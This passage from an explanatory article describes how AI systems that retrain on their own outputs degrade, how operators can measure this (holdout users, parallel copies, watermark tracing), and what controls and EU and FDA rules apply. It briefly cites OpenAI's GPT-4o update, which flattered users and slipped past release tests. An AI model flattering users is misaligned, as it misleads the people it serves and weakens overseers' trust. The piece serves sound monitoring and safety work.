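| MusicLab, with download counts shown | 15% |
| Netflix | 27% |
| MovieLens, three datasets of increasing size | 28%, 30%, 38% |

The order is plausible, but the 11% is a reason for caution, because users who couldn't see download counts had no such feedback to follow. The researchers were also surprised that beer and wine sites scored higher than a food site. They suspect that reviewers of alcohol respond to the same features, such as a wine's age. A high score can therefore reflect shared taste rather than a recommender's influence. The method seems safer for comparing similar sites than for deciding whether a particular site has a problem.

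### Users whom the model doesn't reach

An operator can create outside variation by keeping a random group of users away from the model. Suppose the support company has staff answer a random 5% of customers without drafts, and tracks the share of customers who restarted their router before writing in. Over a year, that share rises from 20% to 35% among customers who get drafted replies, and from 20% to 22% among the others. About 2 of the 15 points then come from changes in the world, and 13 from the assistant.

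The company has to assign each customer to a group permanently, because a customer who received a drafted reply last month is no longer unexposed. Even then, an unexposed customer may hear the router advice from a neighbour, and the employee who answers may have learned it from months of reading drafts. Both effects make the groups more alike, so the comparison tends to understate the assistant's influence. The comparison also can't show whether restarting the router was good advice.

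### Parallel copies

To find out what updates do to the model itself, an operator can run a second copy that processes the same kind of data but discards its updates, as Luo and colleagues did. A copy's loss may change even without updates, for instance because later test passages are harder. They therefore compare the changes in loss from the first test to the last:

$$H = (L_{\text{last}} - L_{\text{first}})_{\text{kept}} - (L_{\text{last}} - L_{\text{first}})_{\text{discarded}}.$$

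A positive *H* means keeping the updates did harm. In a changing world, however, the copy without updates becomes outdated, so a model can outperform it while still amplifying its own mistakes. If a year of updates gains 5 points of accuracy from new rules and loses 2 to amplified errors, the comparison shows only a net gain of 3. It would help to train a third copy on the same number of examples, using only replies that staff wrote or corrected. If that copy does clearly better than the normal model, the unedited drafts are lowering the normal model's accuracy.

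Luo and colleagues also found a signal that an operator can compute before keeping an update. They compared the update's gradient with the gradient for a human-written passage, then measured how much worse the model predicted that passage after the update. The more the gradients opposed each other, the greater the harm tended to be, with rank correlations between −0.50 and −0.79 in four settings. They used the same passage for both measurements, so the result doesn't show that the signal can predict harm on other text.

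One pair of copies is too few. If one run in six goes badly wrong, as in the recorded streams, there is a 40% chance that none of five runs will go wrong. Reducing that chance to below 10% takes 13 runs.

The starting-point test needs two copies of the model that start with opposite habits. Each copy must have its own customers and its own log, or the two may converge by learning from each other.

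Random numbers can spoil any of these comparisons, as Liu and Han found in *Break Step* (2026). They studied vLLM, a program that runs language models. If an operator gives a whole batch of requests one seed (the number that starts a random sequence), every request gets the same random draws. Reusing the seed repeats those draws in the next round, and training strengthens whatever phrases they happened to favour. Liu and Han repeatedly trained a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on its own text and counted how many four-word sequences were still unique after three rounds:

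| Random draws | Unique four-word sequences |
|---|---|
| Shared by all requests, repeated every round | 15.2% |
| Shared by all requests, new every round | 95.5% |
| Separate for each request, repeated every round | 99.8% |
| Separate for each request, new every round | 99.9% |

Most of the loss in the top row required the repeated draws as well as self-consumption, so an operator who saw that row might wrongly blame self-consumption alone. Two copies with the same vocabulary and seed can also write the same phrases, and so appear to agree about the world. Giving each request its own seed prevents both errors. The effect didn't appear at a lower sampling temperature, which makes outputs less random.

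The mistake has probably affected published research. Liu and Han examined data that Kazdan and colleagues released with a 2025 study of model collapse, and found that three quarters of the texts from one round occurred 54 to 60 times each. The study's sampling code would produce 64 copies of each text per call. Liu and Han don't claim that the duplication explains the study's conclusions.

### Scores that improve while the model gets worse

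If the support company tests its assistant on last month's log, 70% of the "correct" answers are the assistant's own unedited drafts. When staff get busier and send 85% of drafts unedited, the share of drafts that exactly match the sent reply rises by 15 points, even if no draft has improved.

Training loss can mislead in a similar way, because it measures how well a model predicts data that it may have written. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on chest X-ray reports, had it write new ones, trained a fresh copy on those, and repeated the process for four generations. The last model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports, which means it predicted the next word with near certainty. On real reports its perplexity was 211.5, equivalent to choosing among about 212 equally likely words.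 In a separate test on a varied set of clinical notes, perplexity on real text rose from 17.5 to 786.6.

Measures of variety can also fail. He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and notes on glaucoma patients. The number of distinct words rose from 11,195 to 37,456, but terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Irrelevant words had replaced medical ones, and a vocabulary count includes both. Samples from Granite-3.3-2B, one of Liu and Han's models, still had almost no repeated four-word sequences when 93% of them contained long runs of symbols.

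The experiment by He and colleagues is an accelerated simulation in which later models never train on real notes, so changes in hospitals would probably be slower. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. In another test, where models wrote reports from real X-rays, the researchers say that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, but also that the final model reported a collapsed lung in 95% of images. The gap between a model's performance on its own text and on real text is more credible than any exact number.

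Test questions from before deployment avoid contamination by the model, but they can penalise adaptation. An assistant that has correctly learned the 14-day refund period will fail an old question whose answer is 30 days. The company can update the questions whose answers have changed. A falling score on the unchanged questions may still be ordinary forgetting rather than amplification. To tell which it is, the company needs to compare the model with a copy trained on the same amount of human-written text. If it picks the best-scoring version every week, it should also hold some questions back, because that version may simply suit the questions used to pick it.

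### Counting and tracing the model's own text

The operator can record what share of each training batch the model wrote. Counting words is more informative than counting replies, because an edited reply may be mostly human or mostly generated. In a study by He and colleagues, two physicians edited 100 generated hospital discharge summaries until they were acceptable. The physicians kept 59% of the text from a model trained on real summaries, but under 22% of the text from the third and fourth generations. So a falling generated share can mean that the model has got worse, while a high share can mean that its drafts are good or that nobody is checking them. An operator can use the share to judge how much amplification is possible, but not to establish that any has happened.

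Such records don't cover text that comes back through the public web or from a data supplier. An operator that watermarked its outputs can look for traces of the watermark in the trained model. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses a watermark in which a secret key and the previous two tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green". The software makes green tokens more likely. A model trained on this text picks up a slight preference for the same tokens after the same pairs of tokens.

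To test for that preference, the operator feeds watermarked text to the model and counts how many of its next-token predictions are green. If the model has not trained on such text, the share should be 25%. Across 225,000 predictions, a share of even 25.4% would be very unlikely by chance (*p* < 0.00001). Sander and colleagues reached that level of confidence with 5% of the training data watermarked when they could see the model's probabilities, and with about 10% when they could see only its outputs.

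The test can raise false alarms, for example when a model repeats watermarked phrases from its prompt. When Sander and colleagues looked only at outputs, they got an average *p*-value below 10<sup>−30</sup> for a model that had not trained on watermarked text, even though they counted each distinct combination of three tokens only once. They solved the problem by leaving out combinations whose first two tokens had already appeared in the prompt. To avoid bias, they also tested a model with a different base model from the one that wrote the watermarked text. An operator testing the next version of its own model can't do this, so it should run the same test on a copy known not to have trained on watermarked outputs. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues also report that some watermark keys give misleading results even on unmarked text (*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*,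 2025). They tried 50 keys for each setting and chose the one with the most accurate false-alarm rate.

A negative result is weaker evidence, because further training can weaken or erase the signal. Sander and colleagues found that further training on human text raised the p-value from about 10<sup>−15</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup>. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), a signal was still detectable after training on 2.94 million unmarked examples, though the p-value rose from about 10<sup>−94</sup> to 10<sup>−36</sup>. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models can lose a learned watermark after further training on normal text. The method also works for images. *BitMark* (2025) detected its watermark in a second image generator's outputs 99.7% of the time, with a 1% false alarm rate.

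Even a clear positive result shows only where the training data came from, not whether it helped or harmed the model. In *TextSeal* (2026), models trained on another model's watermarked reasoning improved by 10% to 15% on school mathematics problems.

### A test plan for the support assistant

The company could run these tests over 12 weeks:

- Save the current assistant. Write 200 questions about rules that have changed since its release and 200 about rules that haven't, with answers from the policy documents.
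- Assign 5% of customers to staff who work without drafts, which gives about 600 messages. Keep their replies out of training. Have every version of the assistant draft replies to these messages too, and ask a reviewer who doesn't know which version wrote each draft to check it against the policies.
- Train a "whole-log" copy each week on 300 randomly chosen replies, and a "corrections" copy on the 300 replies that staff edited or wrote.
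- Train an "own-drafts" copy on replies it writes itself to the week's messages, and a "saved-drafts" copy on replies that the saved assistant writes to the same messages.
- Run every copy several times, with a separate random seed for each request.

| Result | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The whole-log copy beats the saved assistant on changed rules and matches it on unchanged ones | Adaptation |
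| The whole-log copy matches sent replies better but makes as many policy errors | Staff are approving drafts without checking them |
| The corrections copy makes fewer errors than the whole-log copy | Unedited drafts are diluting the corrections or reinforcing mistakes |
| The own-drafts copy gets worse and the saved-drafts copy doesn't | The closed loop can amplify errors |
| Both of those copies get equally worse | The generated text or the training method is at fault, rather than the loop |
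| Replies get longer only where staff see drafts | The assistant is amplifying a habit |
| Replies get longer in both groups | Customers need more detail, or staff have picked up the habit |

New employees who have never seen a draft could help to settle the last case.

Small differences may be due to chance. If two versions differ in correctness on 60 of the 600 messages, a split of 39 to 21 or wider would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the test can detect a difference of about 3 percentage points. Only about 30 of the 600 messages may concern refunds, so the company also needs the written questions about changed rules.

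Twelve weeks may be too short to reveal damage that builds up slowly. The own-drafts and saved-drafts copies don't need live customers, so the company can also run them through several years of old messages. Because nobody corrects the copies' drafts, these runs exaggerate the danger to the real assistant, but they give the company an idea of what to look for if staff stop checking.

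## Which controls prevent self-consumption, and what do they cost?

If the tests show that the support assistant gets worse by training on its own drafts, the company can change the training data or limit which updates it keeps. Controls on data are usually cheaper, but most of them depend on knowing who wrote each piece of text.

### Recording who wrote what

A provenance label records who or what produced a piece of data, and under which model version. The company can save every draft beside the reply that staff sent, and record which model version wrote the draft and whether the employee saw it. This takes little effort if the software does it when the reply is sent. Reconstructing the label later may be impossible, because a sent reply looks the same whoever wrote it.

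With these labels, the company can leave the 700 unedited replies out of training. That removes 70% of its examples and leaves only the 300 replies whose drafts staff found lacking. A model trained only on these learns mostly from hard cases and may start to change answers that were already right. To avoid this, a second employee could check a random 50 of the 700 against the policies, and the company could also train on those that pass.

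The 200 edited replies contain both kinds of text, so they need labels for individual words. The training program can then skip the assistant's words when it calculates the loss:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \ln p(x_i \mid \text{earlier words}),$$

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a word that an employee wrote and 0 for one that the assistant wrote. When an employee changes only "30" to "14" in a 120-word reply, this version gives the new word all the weight instead of less than 1%. The method can't teach the model to leave something out, though, because a deleted sentence leaves no new words to train on. For those replies the company could use preference training, with the sent reply as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one.

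### Watermarks as a filter

Labels in the company's log don't cover text that has left the company and come back, such as a reply that a customer posted on a forum. A watermark can identify some of it. Suppose the company collects 1,000 documents, of which its own model wrote 700, and its filter works about as well as the one Google's translation researchers built, recognising 80% of marked text and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest:

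| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own documents | 700 | 140 |
| Other documents | 300 | 285 |
| The model's share | 70% | 33% |

A third of the remaining text is still the model's own. If the model had written only 100 of the 1,000 documents, the same filter would cut its share from 10% to about 2%. Watermark filters are therefore most useful while the model's share of the data is still small.

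The filter also discards some good text. Losing a wrongly flagged document is minor, but losing an edited reply is worse. An employee may correct the one word that matters and leave most of the watermark intact, so the filter would discard the correction too. Labels are clearly better for the company's own log.

### Fresh data, and when it arrives

Fresh data can limit the damage even if the company leaves some generated text in. Luo and colleagues tested how much is enough by replacing some of the 105 generated chunks in each stream with human-written ones, while keeping every update. This table orders their results by the longest run of generated chunks without a human one:

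| Human-written chunks | Spacing | Longest generated run | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (31%) | Even | 3 | 6% |
| 21 (20%) | Even | 4 | 7% |
| 11 (10%) | Even | 8 | 37% |
| 33 (31%) | In bursts | 12 | 60% |
| 5 (5%) | Even | 17 | 87% |
| None | — | 105 | 100% |

The harm rises with the length of each unbroken run of the model's own text. Eleven evenly spaced chunks of human text worked better than three times as many in bursts, and raising the share of human text from 20% to 31% brought almost no further improvement. This evidence comes from one small model, eight books and a single bursty schedule, so other systems may tolerate longer or shorter runs.

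If a company retrains weekly, the order of replies within the week probably matters little, because training programs usually shuffle the data. The number of updates between deliveries of fresh data is the closer equivalent. Fifty fresh replies every week should then be safer than 650 once a quarter.

Human text also helped when the model read it without training on it. Luo and colleagues placed it in the model's context at regular intervals, and the final loss was 1.57 nats lower than when they skipped those slots. In a separate comparison, 48% of the harm remained with this method, so it is a useful addition but a poor substitute for a better training set.

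The main cost of fresh data is the time people spend producing it. Wei and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses the share and the make-up of the human data together, so as to keep a required level of variety at the lowest collection cost. A simple limit that follows from their update rule shows why the two belong together. If a share *λ* of the training data is generated, and a type of answer *x* has a share *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) of the human data, a perfectly trained model will produce it with probability

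$$p(x) \ge (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

whatever users select. Suppose the chatbot developer wants at least 10% formal answers. It could have people write 20% of the training data, half of it formal, or 10% of the data, all of it formal. The second option needs half as much writing, but the human data no longer represents what people would naturally write. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues relies on a worst-case condition, so it may buy more data than a real system needs.

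Human-written text isn't enough for every system. A bank still needs to approve some applicants at random to learn about those it would otherwise reject, and a platform whose predictions strongly influence behaviour may need a penalty on large predictions.

### Smaller updates and resets

An operator that can't clean its data can limit how far the data moves the model. The simplest way is to make every update smaller. Another is to reset the weights to their starting values at regular intervals. Luo and colleagues measured how much harm each method left on generated text and, in separate runs, how much of the benefit from human text it kept:

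| Method | Harm remaining | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full updates | 100% | 100% |
| Updates a quarter of the size | 78% | 74% |
| Updates a sixteenth of the size | 32% | 45% |
| Reset every 32 chunks | 64% | — |
| Reset every eight chunks | 6% | 44% |

Shrinking the updates mostly reduces the benefit along with the harm. Resetting every eight chunks worked much better, removing 94.2% of the harm while keeping 44.1% of the useful adaptation. In these streams, the harm was barely visible for about the first 8,000 generated tokens (about eight chunks), so each reset came before the loop had done much harm. Resets every 32 chunks came too late to prevent it.

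A reset discards every update made since the previous reset, good or bad. That may be acceptable for a model that reads one long document after another, because it has little need for what it learned from the previous one. It works badly for a support assistant. If the company reset its assistant every eight weeks, the assistant would go back to the old refund period each time.

Luo and colleagues also penalised repeated tokens within a chunk when the model generated text, which left 29% of the harm. The penalty takes little compute and makes the text less degraded, but it doesn't identify which updates are worth keeping.

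### Keeping only updates that help elsewhere

Their method for choosing among updates, Settlement, tests each one before making it permanent. The software computes an update *δ* but applies it only to a temporary copy of the model. It then compares the current weights *W* with the copy's on a human-written passage *q* that played no part in producing the update:

$$A = L(q; W) - L(q; W + \delta).$$

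*A* is the model's loss on a human passage before an update minus its loss after. If *A* is zero or more, the update hasn't made the model worse at predicting the passage, and the software keeps the update. If the loss rises from 3.50 to 3.52 nats, *A* is −0.02 and the software discards the update. The test uses the next human passage to arrive, or one saved from earlier if none does.

Settlement accepted 22 of 936 updates on streams generated by the 125M model and 18 of 312 on streams generated by the 760M model. The final losses were 0.07 nats higher and 0.02 nats lower, respectively, than those of models that kept no generated updates, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. So on generated text, Settlement works mainly by rejecting updates, and the result is about the same as not learning. An operator whose stream contains only generated text could get the same protection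 by switching updates off.

Settlement is more useful when the stream contains something to learn. On human-written streams, it accepted an average of 89 out of 113 updates. It improved prediction by 0.053 nats over refusing every update, while keeping every update improved it by 0.045. The difference is small but statistically clear.

Testing updates separately can miss the harm they do in combination. In one variant, Luo and colleagues computed 113 updates from the same starting weights and tested each one on its own. All 113 passed, but with all of them added together, the model predicted human text 1.09 nats worse than with no updates. Many updates can push the weights in a similar direction, and a step that helps once may overshoot badly when repeated 113 times. Settlement avoids this by testing each update on top of those it has already accepted. OpenAI's GPT-4o release had a similar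 weakness, since each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Settlement is the transfer test that did slightly worse than filtering by source labels when every label was right. The comparison changes as the labels become less reliable:

| Labels that are wrong | Loss when filtering by label | Loss with Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.807 | 3.820 |
| 39% | 3.858 | 3.822 |
| All | 4.254 | 3.824 |

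With 39% of labels wrong, the label filter kept 26 updates from generated text and discarded 18 from human text. Settlement ignores the label on an update's source text, but its test needs some text that the operator knows is human. In the last row, even the labels used to find that text were wrong, and Settlement still accepted every update from human text and none from generated text. This may not hold elsewhere, because a test passage that the model wrote could favour updates that reinforce its habits. Settlement's practical advantage is that an operator can guard the labels on a small test set more easily than those on its whole log.

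Settlement can also use task scores. The agent in the simulated online shop reached 18.5% exact success this way (about 28 of 150 shopping tasks), compared with 10.5% (about 16) for the closed loop and 16.0% (24) with updates off. Settlement beat the closed loop in all five runs, which is fairly good evidence that it prevents harm. The evidence that it works better than no learning is weak, because the gain is about four tasks, and the tasks that decided which updates to keep came from the same pool as the final test and may have overlapped with it.

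The results for the household agent were similar. Settlement avoided the complete failures of the closed loop and finished 83% to 84% of all tasks, compared with 82% for the agent with updates off, a difference that Luo and colleagues don't claim is a reliable gain. Testing added 480 attempts to each run's 274 tasks of actual work, because the current agent and its updated copy each attempted 20 test tasks on twelve occasions. Even 20 tasks is a small test. If two agents each succeed 82% of the time and their results are independent, the copy will win about four comparisons in ten by luck.

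### Restarts, release tests and rollback

An operator that trains new versions in batches can restart each round from the base model and train on all the data it has chosen to keep. Unlike a reset, a restart lets the model relearn what was useful. In the preference experiments of Roe and colleagues, restarting mostly stopped traits from growing. But it doesn't remove a habit already in the saved data, so it works best with provenance labels.

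Restarts take more computing power and require the operator to keep old data. If a company retrains every week on all the data since January, it processes 1,378 weeks' worth of data by the end of the year, about 26 times as much as if it trained on each week once. The company may be able to afford this for a small support assistant but not for a frontier model. If privacy rules require the company to delete old conversations, the model will lose what it learned from them at the next restart.

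In a release test, the operator compares a new version with the current one before it reaches users, using evidence that wasn't used as the training reward. This applies the idea behind Settlement to a whole product. OpenAI had no such test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update.

A test can also miss a slow decline. Suppose each weekly version is half a percentage point less accurate than the last, and the test can detect only differences of 3 points or more. Every version passes, but after 20 weeks the assistant's accuracy has fallen 10 points. The company can catch this by comparing each candidate with a version from several months ago as well as with the current one. The old version will do worse on questions about new rules, so the comparison should use questions whose answers haven't changed.

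Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a bad one has reached users. The operator needs a saved copy of everything that affects the system's behaviour, including its weights, instructions and stored memory. OpenAI began restoring the earlier GPT-4o within days of the update. The main drawback is that rollback also discards anything useful the system has learned since the saved version, and more is lost the longer the problem goes unnoticed.

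Rolling back a bad version doesn't remove the outputs it has already produced. If the support company withdraws a version after three weeks, its log still contains about 2,100 unedited replies from that version. Without version labels, the next training run will include them as ordinary examples. OpenAI had a similar problem with its goblins, which were already in fine-tuning data by the time it found the cause.

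### The controls side by side

| Control | Route it addresses | Evidence | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, with unedited outputs left out | Outputs become training targets | Slightly better than Settlement when labels are right | Fewer examples, mostly hard ones | Labels are wrong or missing |
| Watermark filter | Outputs return through the web | Over 80% of marked translations recognised | Some good text and many corrections | Other companies' text carries no mark it can read |
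| Regular fresh data | All four, if it covers the missing cases | 20% human text left 7% of the harm in a small model | People's time | It comes in bursts, or its writers have picked up the model's habits |
| Frequent resets | Outputs become training targets | 94% of the harm removed in a small model | Over half the useful adaptation | Resets come too late |
| Settlement | Training targets, and selection if the test is independent | Little harm left on generated text, gains on human text | Many extra tests | The test is small or contaminated |
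| Restart from the base model | Habits that build up in the weights | Traits mostly stopped growing | Storage and repeated training | The saved data carries the habit |
| Release test | Any route whose effects it measures | GPT-4o shows what a gap in the tests can miss | Delay and reviewers' time | Nobody tests for the habit, or it grows slowly |
| Rollback | None, but it limits the damage | OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update | Recent learning | Bad outputs stay in the data |

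Most of the experimental evidence in the table comes from small models on artificial streams, so it is better for ranking the controls than for predicting how much each would help in a product. I would put labels first for almost any operator, since fresh data, restarts and rollback all work better with them.

### A plan for the support assistant

Suppose that writing a reply without a draft takes an employee at most four minutes longer than checking a draft, and that a second check of a finished reply takes two minutes. The company could then do the following every week:

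- Have staff answer 100 of the 1,000 messages without seeing a draft, spread over the week and over different employees. Fifty of these replies go into training and the other 50 into the release test.
- Have a second employee check 50 of the replies that staff sent unedited, and train only on those that pass.
- Train on the replies that staff wrote themselves, and on the words they changed in the replies they edited.
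- Restart from the original model, using all the saved training data except replies that quote a rule no longer in force.
- Compare the new version with the current one and with the version from three months ago, and keep every version in case of a rollback.

The extra work takes at most 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. At the earlier rates, the 900 messages with drafts would produce about 90 replaced replies and 180 edited ones, so each week yields up to 370 training examples. After a year, the company would have about 19,000, still enough for only a small training run. Removing outdated replies also prevents the old refund period from remaining in the training data for decades, as it could have in the growing pool.

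Fifty test messages a week are too few to compare two versions of the model reliably. Pooling four weeks would give the company 200. If the two versions differ in correctness on 20 of those, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the company could detect a difference of about 5 percentage points. It would need written policy questions to catch smaller errors, particularly on rare subjects. The company can leave out watermarks unless it also trains on text from the web, and it doesn't need resets if it restarts from the original model each time.

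This plan would probably stop the assistant from learning its own unchecked mistakes. It would do less about how the assistant's replies affect customers. If customers have learned from the assistant to restart their routers before writing in, their messages will reflect that advice no matter who answers them. Never using the assistant's drafts for the same 10% of customers would let the company measure this effect but not prevent it.

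### What the law requires

The support company would choose these controls for its own reasons, but the EU's AI Act makes controlling feedback loops a legal duty for some other systems. Its strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also names credit assessment as one of these uses. The second covers products, such as medical devices, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

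The lending model from earlier would therefore be covered, but an assistant that answers refund questions probably wouldn't be. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, even if a person checks its outputs. If the support company let an AI system use its log to rate employees by how often they edit drafts, that system could count as high-risk, since Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives performance management as an example of a high-risk purpose.

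Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to design these systems so that there is little or no risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to address any remaining feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". The phrase "input for future operations" seems broad enough to include stored notes and retrieved documents as well as training data. But the article gives no threshold or test, and it is unclear whether "biased" includes an error such as an outdated rule.

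Developers have had little guidance on how to interpret this rule. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions, which include the rule. According to Data Protection Report, most of the technical standards meant to show developers how to comply were still being prepared in May 2026.

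Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, so weekly updates would be impractical if each one counted as substantial. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that point.

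A lender might state in advance that it will retrain its model each month, which data it will use, how much approval rates may move, and which tests every version must pass. It could then update the model within those limits. To set credible limits, the lender would have to know how its feedback loop behaves, because unforeseen drift is hard to describe as pre-determined. That gives providers a reason to run parallel copies and release tests before the first assessment. However, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, including credit models, so an outside body might not examine the limits.

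These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes to the Act's text. The wording of Articles 15(4) and 43(4) stayed the same. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 29 November 2026) still gives the December 2027 date for Annex III systems.

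Systems in use before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is an open question whether years of small learned updates add up to a significant design change. A bank that buys a credit model and retrains it on its own loans may also take on a provider's duties, since Data Protection Report lists substantial modification as one way this can happen.

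Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act may make watermark filters more useful, because it requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs in a machine-detectable form. According to Osborne Clarke, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. A developer collecting web pages could then recognise more text from other companies' models, if it can read their marks and the marks survive editing.

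In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their marketing applications. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance isn't binding, but the agency reviews the plan before the first update, which is a stronger outside check than the lender's self-assessment in the EU.

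A plan of this kind works only if its tests are sound. If a model's warnings lead doctors to save patients, a new version that rates those patients as low-risk may match the recorded deaths better than the old one. A manufacturer whose authorised plan is to release whichever version best predicts recorded deaths would then be following that plan by releasing the more dangerous model.
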